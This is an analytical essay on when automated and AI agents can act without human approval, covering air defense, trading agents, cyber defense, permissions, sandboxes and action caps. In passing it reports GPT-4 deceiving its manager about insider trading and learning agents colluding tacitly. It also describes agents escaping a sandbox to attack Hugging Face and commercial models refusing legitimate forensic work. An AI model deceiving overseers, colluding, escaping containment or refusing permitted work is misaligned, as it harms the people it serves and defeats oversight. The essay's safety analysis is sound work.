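Patriot's small set of actions limited the harm it could do. A battery carries a fixed number of interceptors and can aim them only at objects in the air within its range. Three men died, but the system's error could not have caused a very different kind of disaster. However, having few possible actions did not affect whether the system chose the right one.

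### Orders that do harm only together

In trading, the information in an order is reliable, but a check on single orders can miss harm that builds up across many of them. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The regulators' joint report gave a central role to a fund that was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As prices fell, high-speed firms began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

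Each of the program's orders was small and close to the current price. Checking them one at a time at a gateway would have given no reason to reject any of them, because the damage depended on how many others were selling and how few were buying. The fall in the futures market stopped only after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The exchange could do this because every order for the contract passed through it.

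### Weapons outside the narrow envelope

Automated air defense completes engagements without human help, but "only within a narrow envelope" and under parameters people set in advance, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. The article contrasts this with AI that helps choose targets. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritize targets. It ran Anthropic's Claude model.

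Targeting software also has a simple output, such as a location and a priority, but that isn't enough to tell whether an attack is justified. Someone has to judge what a building is for, who is inside, and whether the military gain is worth the harm to civilians. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope software could compare a planned target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to look at. That could catch a school on an outdated target list, but it would miss a family sheltering in a warehouse.

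The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates each action, and anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document isn't public, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and NDTV carried their account. Under this change, the military would give up approval of each action but keep the power to interrupt, as a Phalanx crew does. Unlike Phalanx, however, these systems would attack many kinds of targets, and no fixed profile separates the right targets from the wrong ones.

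The Pentagon official who told the reporters that a human is always in the loop also said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements are consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the passage about AI initiating actions concerns the future. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

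Some weapons may already operate outside these narrow conditions. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which cites a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone toward the gas station and AI on board then picked the target. Specialists who examined the wreckage believe the software was aiming at propane tanks. If they are right, the drone had almost as few possible actions as an air-defense gun and may have identified its target correctly, but it still killed civilians. This problem rarely arises with Phalanx because few civilians are in the path of an incoming missile and destroying the missile is nearly always the right thing to do.

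In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. He argues that they can't replace human judgment in close ground combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

Ramos's own experience in 2009 complicates his argument. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio traffic all pointed to the same place, so he authorized his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. As in the Tornado case, human judgment failed largely because the person deciding had only misleading information. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped. The Patriot cases also suggest that the sky is less orderly than he assumes when thousands of friendly aircraft are flying. His boundary still seems roughly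 right, because a profile based on speed and height works most of the time against missiles, and nobody has a comparable profile for judging a person in a window.

The US government is pushing for wider use of autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to be operating in an initial form by October 1, 2027. Ship guns stayed narrow for decades largely because of the job they do, so their history is weak evidence that the next generation of weapons will stay narrow, although many of the new machines may have tight limits.

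### Language models and learning algorithms as traders

Trading programs are becoming less narrow as well, at least in how they reach decisions. A conventional program follows its programmers' rules about prices and volumes, whereas a language model can read the news, assess a company and decide to sell. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that professional firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she expects this could change quickly. Amateur investors may be ahead of them. The American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

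Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents based on language models. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven designs had published code, but none of it enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells a holding once it has lost a set amount) outside the model. The missing controls are less of a concern because none of the published code could send real orders, and anyone who connected it to a market would normally go through a broker, whose gateway would apply its own limits.

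The researchers then tested how three language models from 2026 would manage a shareholding. All three sold everything after reading one fake headline. They also sold everything when shown the fake press release that cut the market value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions as these models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrived almost together. In a separate test without fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 percent, about the size of the one in 2010, to 17.3 percent.

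A broker's exposure check would not prevent these sales, because an agent that sells everything it owns has zero exposure, which is below the cap. The pause that American exchanges now apply to individual shares didn't start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. In real markets, that pause begins only after a price has been stuck at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, so a very fast crash might be over first. In the simulation, a combination of hard loss limits and an automatic freeze on orders, both outside the model, prevented the headline crash and kept the 2010-sized crash from deepening.

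A simulated market of near-identical agents may crash more easily than a real one. Real investors use different models, hold different shares and disagree about the news, and some would buy when prices fell, so a real crash could take far more agents. But agents that share models and news feeds may disagree less than people do. Wang and Saxena cite one study in which ten AI forecasters provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters would.

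Older research shows another problem that an order check would miss. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio and gave it an insider tip about a merger. The model often bought the shares and then hid the real reason from its manager. Such an order can be normal in size and price, because the offense depends on what the trader knew. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may behave better, but the gateway would still not detect the problem.

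Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied simpler programs that learned to trade by trial and error in a simulated market (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025). The programs learned to compete less than fully with one another, which kept their profits high. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. A regulator who examined their orders one by one would find nothing wrong.

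Breeden is mainly concerned about the whole market. She argues that if many agents respond in the same way to the same trigger, they could make prices swing more violently in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from those people gave them. Regulators would therefore need to consider both whether each firm uses its models competently and whether the financial system has ways to observe and contain what the agents do together. She raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is also running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

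Breeden also considers it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything agents do, and notes that regulators didn't write the existing rules with autonomous agents in mind. The Bank had insisted for years that those rules were sufficient, so Seers (2026), reporting on the speech, saw a possible change of approach. But Breeden was describing a risk, not something that had already happened, and she presented the kill switches as an idea to explore.

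### Which features contained the harm

These systems could take few actions, which limited the kinds of harm they could cause. Knight's faulty server could lose the firm's money and disturb share prices, but it couldn't delete customers' records, and a Patriot battery could hit only what was in the air. People knew roughly what mistakes to expect and could prepare for them, but the small set of actions did little to make any single mistake less severe.

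Checks before an action could limit the severity of harm if they measured the harm itself. A cap on exposure does this for a trading firm's own losses. Patriot's profile measured clues to an object's identity instead, and an order check includes no information about what other traders are about to do. The claim that measurable limits made it safe for people to stop approving each action is therefore strongest for a single trading firm's losses, weaker for air defense, and weakest for the stability of a whole market.

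A check also has to be somewhere that every action must pass through, as Knight discovered. The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 worked because every order for the contract had to go through the exchange, even though no one had foreseen what that particular selling program would do. Patriot had no similar point where someone could compare its tracks with everything the rest of the coalition knew about coalition aircraft. Better links between units, which the Defense Science Board wanted, would have come closer to providing one.

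Having an accountable operator helped least during the incidents themselves. The trained crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and Knight's staff took most of an hour to stop the trades. Accountability helped more between incidents, because a system's limits improve after a failure only if someone is responsible for the system. Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares after the Flash Crash, and the SEC's $12 million fine against Knight gave other brokers a reason to check that their own limits were connected.

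Most of these safeguards don't depend on the machine being simple. A language model may read thousands of articles before it decides to trade, but if it can reach the market only through a broker's gateway, it can only place, change and cancel orders there, and the gateway can check each order as easily as if a person had typed it. The protection weakens when the model has other tools. A fake press release made Emulex's stock crash in 2000, and an agent with an email account could send one without the gateway checking it.

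## Cyber defense, where deadlines are real and boundaries are not clear

Security software acted without human approval long before language models existed. When it detects a possible intruder, much of it blocks a network address, isolates a machine or revokes a credential. These actions are as simple as an order to sell shares, and staff can usually reverse them. The harm from a mistake depends on which address, machine or credential the software picked.

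### Block, isolate, revoke

A server that accepts logins from the internet may receive thousands of guessed passwords a day. A common defense counts the failed logins from each network address and blocks any address that reaches a limit, such as five failures in ten minutes. The block usually expires after a set time, such as an hour, and an administrator can lift it sooner. If a forgetful employee at home triggers the block, he has to wait. But thousands of people at a university or on a mobile network may share one address, and then one person's typing errors lock them all out.

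Isolating a machine cuts it off from the rest of the network. Security software might do this when an unfamiliar program encrypts 500 files in a minute, which is typical of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays. The machine keeps a single connection to the security company's servers, so an analyst can examine it remotely and release it with a click. New backup software can also encrypt files that quickly. Isolating a laptop by mistake stops one person's work for a while, but isolating the server that holds a hospital's patient records leaves every ward without access to them.

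Revoking a credential cancels a password, key or login session. One trigger is two logins too far apart for the time between them. If an account logs in from London and, thirty minutes later, from Singapore, about 10,900 kilometers away, its owner would have had to travel at almost 22,000 kilometers per hour. Either someone has stolen her password or she is using a service that routes her traffic through Singapore. In the second case, she can prove who she is and log in again. But programs have credentials too, and revoking a key that forty internal services share can stop all forty until engineers install a new one in each.

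All three triggers are measurable, but like Patriot's target profile, they measure clues to harm rather than harm itself. An attacker can set one off on purpose, for example by entering wrong passwords until the system locks out an employee.

A company could limit the harm by listing the machines that other services depend on and forbidding the software to isolate them, but this works only if the list is accurate. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece in favor of autonomous defense, concedes that many organizations know least about the hardest parts of their networks, such as unmanaged devices and industrial equipment. It warns that AI-driven defense without that knowledge becomes "automated guesswork".

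### Seconds or minutes to contain an intruder

An intruder who gets into one machine usually wants to reach others. Security firms call the time between entering the first machine and moving to another "breakout time", and defenders have that long to isolate the first machine. This is a hard deadline, since the intruder would spread just as fast even if every other company's defenders slowed down.

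The available figures all come from companies that sell protection against intruders and measure their own customers' incidents. CrowdStrike put the average breakout time of financially motivated attackers at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds, according to CyberScoop. ReliaQuest gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of 4 minutes. The averages are fairly close, but the fastest times differ by a factor of nine, which is unsurprising because each describes a single extreme case. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the fastest intruders began taking data out 72 minutes after they got in.

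If an intruder takes the average 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine, someone on duty has time to approve a response. Suppose the software raises an alert as soon as the intruder gets in, and an analyst takes 4 minutes to notice it, 12 to understand it, 1 to decide and 1 to isolate the machine. She finishes in 18 minutes. An intruder who needs only 27 seconds has moved on before she notices the alert. If the company has no night shift, an intruder who arrives at three in the morning can take hours and still move on before anyone responds.

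Some criminal groups specialize in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which steals data or demands a ransom. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026*, which summarizes investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That figure doesn't measure how quickly attackers spread to another machine. The time fell largely because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in itself. The pattern appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

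Many intruders are in no hurry. In Mandiant's cases, the median time before detection rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122 days. When an intruder has been inside for two weeks, waiting ten more minutes for an analyst to approve a response rarely matters much, unless the intruder notices that the defenders have found him and starts destroying things.

### Days or weeks to patch a flaw

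Patching has a longer deadline. After someone publishes a software flaw and the maker releases a fix, each user has to install the fix before attackers use the flaw against them.

An independent study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), measured how quickly attackers exploit software flaws. It tracked about 100,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, there was public evidence that attackers had exploited between 1.4 and 2.4 percent of them, depending on the group of companies that made the software. Attackers were using half of the exploited flaws in products from 13 large American organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, on or before the day of publication. The median time from publication to exploitation was 6 days for 26 other large companies outside China, 17 days for thousands of remaining vendors, and 175 days for Chinese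 companies. Mosk attributes the Chinese figure to slower detection of the attacks.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), from Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center, reports a much longer interval. It covers 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. When that evidence came after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days. The evidence came before disclosure for only 69 flaws. The data include much older flaws than Mosk's, and most of the exploitation dates are the dates a catalog listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. Mosk followed each flaw for less than three years, so his data can't include attacks that began later. Both studies use the date of the evidence rather than the date of the attack, so the true intervals are shorter than either suggests.

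People who call for removing humans from cyber defense often cite a more alarming source, the Zero Day Clock, which a coalition of security researchers maintains. According to The Cipher Brief, the clock's mean time from disclosure to first exploit fell below one month in 2025 and below one day in 2026, and is projected to reach one minute by 2028. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) applied the same kind of clock to data up to July 1, 2026, but fitted a curve to the median instead of the mean, and that curve doesn't reach one hour until 2030.

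Part of the decline comes from the clock grouping flaws by year of publication. By July 1, 2026, attackers had had at most six months to exploit a flaw published that year, but about eight years to exploit one from 2018. Slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet, so they are missing from the recent averages. Mosk avoids this problem by also counting, for every flaw, the attacks within a fixed period after publication, such as 90 days.

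Older flaws can also look slower to exploit than they were. The US government's catalog of exploited flaws began in November 2021 with 287 entries, so a flaw from early 2019 could show a gap of more than two years even if attackers had used it immediately. Attackers may well have become faster, but a curve that mixes these effects is a poor basis for predicting one-minute attacks.

Defenders, meanwhile, take weeks to install patches. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's annual report, making this the most common route, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. The median time to install a patch rose by 11 days in a year to about 43 days, based on the previous year's figure of 32 days in Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*. Verizon's data come from many contributors, including Tenable, which sells tools for finding unpatched flaws.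 The data cover incidents up to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate the strongest AI models for finding flaws.

If an engineer takes one hour to approve a patch, skipping her approval shortens a 43-day patching process by about 0.1 percent. The rest of the time goes to finding the affected machines, testing the patch and waiting until the system can be taken offline. The Cipher Brief argues that reviewing AI-written patches is, in some settings, the step that makes defenders lose. That could be true of a flaw such as React2Shell, which attackers exploited within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Even then, staff can often block access to the vulnerable service immediately and review the patch while the service is blocked.

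Faster approval doesn't help against an attack that begins before a patch exists. Mandiant estimates that attacks on a flaw began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) finds a median window of 9 days and a mean of 34 for flaws that attackers used before a patch was available. During that window, defenders can only contain the intruder.

The number of patches may put more pressure on human reviewers than the deadlines do. Mosk studied Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. These companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese firms without access. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the number that attackers exploited didn't measurably change. But Anthropic said its partners had found more than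 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. A company with a thousand patches waiting for review may be tempted to stop reviewing them even if each could safely wait a week.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file that its security software would use to recognize a certain kind of malicious activity. The file used 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory it shouldn't have. Because the software runs in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

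Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Technicians had to start many of them by hand, one at a time, and delete the file.

The software had a narrow purpose, and the file was supposed to change only what the software looked for. The file had a wide effect because the software had deep access to each computer and CrowdStrike could reach millions of computers at once. The company's distribution system was a choke point, but it spread the mistake instead of stopping it. CrowdStrike had an automatic check on the file, but an error in that check let the file through.

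CrowdStrike used such files to respond quickly to new attack methods and sent them to all customers at about the same time. It released new versions of the software itself more gradually. Since machines crashed soon after they received the file, a ten-minute trial on a thousand of them would probably have revealed the fault. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages.

People at CrowdStrike chose to release the file and no AI made a decision, so the outage is evidence about the reach of security tools rather than about autonomy. But an AI agent that can change security settings throughout a company has a similar reach there, and it may write a new change every few minutes.

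### Agents that investigate and repair

Suppose an intruder steals a key to a retailer's order system at three in the morning. Older security software can revoke the key. A general-purpose agent could also read the logs, work out how the intruder got in, issue new keys to the services that need them, fix the faulty code, install the new version and delete whatever the intruder left behind.

These steps have different deadlines. Revoking the key can't wait, because the intruder is using it. Rewriting the code can wait until morning if the agent closes the vulnerable page in the meantime. Deleting the intruder's files can and should wait, because it can't be undone and may destroy evidence. The research firm ISG warns that AI-written fixes can be incomplete, add new defects or ignore what other systems depend on, and it recommends testing, approval and a plan for reversing each fix.

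With the work split this way, cyber defense fits less neatly into the part of the opening table that combines open-ended actions with deadlines too short for a person. It still belongs there when containment itself requires judgment. If the intruder has keys to several services and switches to another whenever one is closed, the agent may have to choose between shutting down the payment system and leaving it exposed. It can't make that choice by counting failed logins, and it may not have time to ask a person.

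Companies already use agents for the investigative part of cyber defense. A marketing director at the security firm Huntress told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the company's agent compiles signals, writes incident reports, and passes a case to human analysts when it isn't confident in its findings. Analysts therefore aren't handed the cases in which the agent is confident but wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI took about ten days to tell Hugging Face whose agents they were.

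Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a response that combined old and new forms of defense. The company revoked credentials and rebuilt machines, as it might have done ten years earlier. It also used a language model to sort alerts and had agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The agents were only reading records, so a mistake would have misled the staff but not directly broken anything. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers.

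Afterward, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This was one of the remedies, and it doesn't require giving up human approval.

A later episode makes a stronger case for automatic action. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a complaint that California filed in November 2026 and that no court has tested. The complaint alleges that an agent escaped its restrictions during a training run on September 20, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but had nothing in place to stop the run automatically, so it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If the alarm had been false, an automatic pause would have delayed training, but OpenAI could have resumed the run once someone had checked.

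### The dispute over human approval

IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* reported what three security executives said about human approval at RSAC, a large industry conference, in March 2026. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products business, said that a person in the loop is "just too slow" for many defenses when an AI agent is attacking. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, focused on scale and reliability, saying that companies rely most on technical, automated controls that they can prove over time. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said his company had already removed people from "some high-confidence use cases".

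It also reported opposing views. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, which sells code-security tools, said many organizations don't have mature enough security to take on more staff, let alone hand control to AI. David Boda, who is responsible for security at Nationwide, a British building society, said he wouldn't let an agent lead his defense today, but he considers it his job to make that possible in case organized crime starts using the technology.

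DeSouza has products to sell, but Smith and Khalfan, like Boda, are responsible for defending their own companies, so commercial interest doesn't explain the disagreement. Part of it arises because they have different actions in mind. PayPal could let software block suspicious logins while Nationwide refuses to let an agent direct its response to an intrusion, and both could be right.

Later statements were often less absolute than the slogans. Joe Slowik of Dataminr, which sells AI-based alerts, told a London conference in June that defenses relying only on people are "doomed to fail", but he ended by saying that humans will still make decisions, with AI's help. In August, security leaders at the Black Hat conference asked for human oversight of high-risk actions, and for narrow permissions and audit trails for each agent, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026).

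Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposed a test for when to stop requiring human approval. A company records an agent's decisions, has people check whether they would have decided the same way, and drops approval as the rate of agreement approaches 100 percent. This would at least replace intuition with data. But the rate counts every decision equally. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a month and people agree with 99.5 percent of them, they still disagree with five, and the harm from each depends on whether the agent isolated a laptop or shut down the payment system. Agreement on ordinary days is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave during an unusual attack.

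A better test would include the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss from waiting for approval if it is real, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting without approval is worth it on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose waiting would let a real intruder do $500,000 of damage. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, the software should act even when only one alert in 2,500 is real. If wrongly shutting down the payment system for an hour costs $300,000, it should act only when the probability that the alert is real is above 37.5 percent. If staff could restore payments in five minutes, the false alarm would cost about $25,000 and the threshold would fall to about 5 percent.

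This is why most proposals for autonomous defense include narrow scope and reversibility. Computer Weekly lists them among four conditions, along with knowledge of what depends on each machine and an explanation of why the system acted. Narrow scope caps *C*, and reversibility lowers it. Both have to apply to an action's consequences as well as to the action itself. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file quickly, but the crashed computers stayed down, and reconnecting a hospital's server doesn't undo the delay to a postponed operation.

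Staff also have to stop an agent before they can reverse what it did. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 56 percent of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Only 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour. An agent making one change a minute would make sixty in an hour, and later changes may depend on earlier ones.

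Nobody can reliably estimate *C* in advance for code that an agent writes freely, so the formula gives no threshold. That is a good reason to keep requiring approval for code changes, which can usually wait for it. Shutting down the payment system is a harder case, because it may be urgent as well as costly. But since the retailer already knows the choice could arise, its managers can decide in advance whether the agent may close payments at night, for how long and on what evidence, much as a ship's officer decides before any missile appears whether to switch Phalanx to automatic.

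## What a limit can mean for a general-purpose agent

A retailer can plan for the decision to close its payment system, but it can't plan for everything an agent might do with a command line, so it also needs limits that work on actions nobody foresaw. Brokers have such limits for orders. The first difficulty in applying them to agents is that people can tell little about a computer command's consequences from the command itself.

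### An order and a command

The price and quantity of an order are enough for a broker's computer to work out how much money is at stake.

Suppose the overnight coding agent issues a command to copy a file called "export" to a storage folder called "reports". This is a routine backup if the folder is private, but a data breach if the folder is open to the internet and the file contains customers' addresses. The command can be identical in both cases because it doesn't include the folder's privacy setting, which someone may have changed yesterday.

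A checker could look up whether a folder is public before allowing the copy, which would turn "never copy files to a public folder" into a measurable limit. But the company publishes some files on purpose, such as press releases and price lists. To allow those, the checker also has to look inside the file. Searching for anything that resembles an address or a card number would catch the customer list but miss a memo about an unannounced merger. Each extra lookup covers more cases, but there are always some in which a person would have to know what the file means and who is supposed to read it.

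*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), gives an example of a limit that tracks the wrong variable. A company's monitors count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record their targets. If the agent switches from deleting ten items an hour from a scratch copy of the code to deleting ten an hour from the main version, the count doesn't change. More counters wouldn't detect the switch, but a single monitor that records the target would.

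An order can also hide the trader's intent. In "spoofing", a trader places a large order that she intends to cancel, so that others think demand is strong. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), its partner Joe Hall argues that the law on market manipulation has always assumed someone who intends to mislead, and that AI agents threaten this assumption directly. A spoofing order has the same fields as an honest one, so a broker can tell from them how much its customer could lose, but not whether the customer is honest. Even so, a broker can learn far more from those fields than anyone can from the fields of a copy command.

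The bigger difference is that a command can start a program. "Run the migration script" is one command, but the script may carry out a million steps. To judge the command, a checker would have to predict what the script will do.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no checker can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether it will delete the customer table at some point. The same holds for any other property of what programs do, provided some programs have it and others lack it.

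Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward, looking for one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers, and deletes the customer table if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying to find out whether such a number exists since 1742, and nobody knows. A perfect checker would have to settle that question to determine whether the table is safe. Someone could also attach the deletion to the end of any other harmless program, and the checker would then have to determine whether that program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs.

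However, the theorem covers only checkers that must always answer and always be right. A checker can still be safe if it rejects every program it can't show to be harmless. For example, a checker that accepts only scripts made up of fifteen approved commands, none of which can delete a table or start another program, will never let through a script that deletes a table. It will also reject many harmless scripts. If the agent writes 200 harmless scripts in a night and the checker rejects 15 percent of them, the agent is stopped 30 times.

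The company also doesn't have to predict what a program will do if it can block the harmful step when the program attempts it. If the agent's database account doesn't have permission to delete tables, the deletion fails whatever the script contains. Alternatively, the company can run the script for a minute on a copy of the database and see whether it deletes anything in that minute, although the script could behave differently on the real database.

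Rice's theorem therefore explains less of the problem than it seems to. Even a perfect prediction of what the script does would show only that it deletes an old table. Someone would still have to know whether the company needs that table, and no analysis of the script can determine that.

### Permissions and isolated environments

The most common substitute for an order check is a permission, which determines the tools an agent may use and what it may use them on. meelod distinguishes what a system can propose, what it can prepare, what it can carry out with approval, and what it shouldn't be able to do at all. A purchasing agent might be able to compare suppliers and fill in a contract but not sign it.

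Permissions work best where an agent's actions already have to pass through a single point of control. Robinhood customers can connect an outside company's AI agent to an account set aside for agent trading, and the agent can place trades only in that account, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). If a customer puts $2,000 in such an account and the account only allows buying shares with that money, the agent can't lose more than $2,000.

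Permission to use a tool allows bad uses as well as good ones, and two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. An agent that may read customer records and send email can email the records to a stranger. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a company that reviews its tools one at a time will probably miss some bad combinations. Permissions also tend to widen over time, as users get tired of confirming actions.

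An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a separate or simulated computer that an agent can use freely but that lets little in or out. The company can give its coding agent a copy of the billing database and let it delete tables, because nobody depends on the copy. A sandbox is probably the best substitute for measurable limits in programming, since it lets the agent act freely where mistakes do little harm and restricts what crosses the boundary.

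Work that people take out of a sandbox can still harm the company. A migration script may pass every test on a copy of the database and then corrupt the live one, because the live one contains dates in a format the copy lacked. The sandbox's boundary can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. And some work can't be done in a sandbox at all, such as negotiating with a supplier, because the agent has to be able to reach the supplier.

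### A hundred payments of $1,000

Suppose the company lets an agent pay small bills and caps each payment at $1,000. One night, the agent makes a hundred payments of $1,000. Each payment is within the cap, but the company has spent $100,000.

The company needs a cap on the total as well. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the payments the agent makes in a day, and *B* is the daily budget, the gateway should allow a payment only if

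*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≤ *B*

With a budget of $5,000, the gateway blocks the sixth payment. The total counted against the budget has to include payments the bank hasn't completed yet, as with a broker's exposure check.

A daily cap is not enough on its own. At $5,000 a day, the agent could spend $100,000 in twenty days, and ten copies with separate budgets could spend $50,000 in one day. So the company also needs a monthly cap and a shared total for all agents that draw on the account. With these, the amount it can lose through payments has a firm upper bound even if a fraudster completely deceives the agent, which makes this limit as good as any in trading.

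A spending cap does not prevent harm that involves no payment. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) includes the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a grieving customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterward. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The chatbot had spent no money and had sent one ordinary reply, so neither a spending cap nor a rate cap would have stopped it. The customer lost only a few hundred dollars, but an equally short message telling a hospital that a recalled device was safe could kill someone.

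Nagaraj and Lee explain why putting a price on such harms and capping the total doesn't work well. Banks can hold capital as a reserve against losses because both are measured in money. An agent might leak records, misdirect funds and break a regulation in one session, and there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record and a dollar. Anyone who picks a rate is making a moral judgment that the number conceals. A reserve also can't make leaked data secret again.

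Some of the harms meelod lists would be hard even to notice, including a bad decision about someone's benefits, a biased hiring screen and a misleading medical summary. They have no equivalent of the price limits that trigger a pause in trading. If a hiring agent rejects slightly too many older applicants each week, no single rejection looks wrong, and the pattern may take a year of records to detect.

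### Counting an agent's steps

Limits can also apply to how long an agent works alone. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a cap on the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. Osogami's main concern is catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Nobody can list the conditions that would lead to one, and an agent sees only a small part of the world anyway, but its actions can be counted.

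In the simplest version of the rule, regulators would allow sequences of *T* actions once there is strong evidence that sequences of *T* − 1 actions are very safe. Developers would submit a description of the actions their agent can take, the cap they propose, and the evidence for shorter sequences. The count could include only actions that affect something outside the agent, such as calls to other software, and not internal reasoning.

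There is a simple argument for such a cap. If each action has a small, independent probability *h* of causing harm, the probability that at least one of *T* actions does so is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

If each action independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a sequence of 100 actions causes harm about 1 percent of the time, and a sequence of 10,000 about 63 percent of the time. A cap of 100 actions would require a person to check the agent's work long before the risk became that large. This argument for a cap is weaker if the agent is following a harmful plan, because the actions are then not independent and the harm may come as early as the third action.

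Osogami's proposal also assumes that developers have already excluded actions that are dangerous on their own. He acknowledges that this is impossible for some agents and says that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to make safe individually. By that standard, a coding agent with an unrestricted command line isn't ready, even with a cap on its steps. It can also bypass the cap unintentionally, because one command can start a script with a million steps. A cap on steps can therefore supplement permissions and sandboxes but can't replace them.

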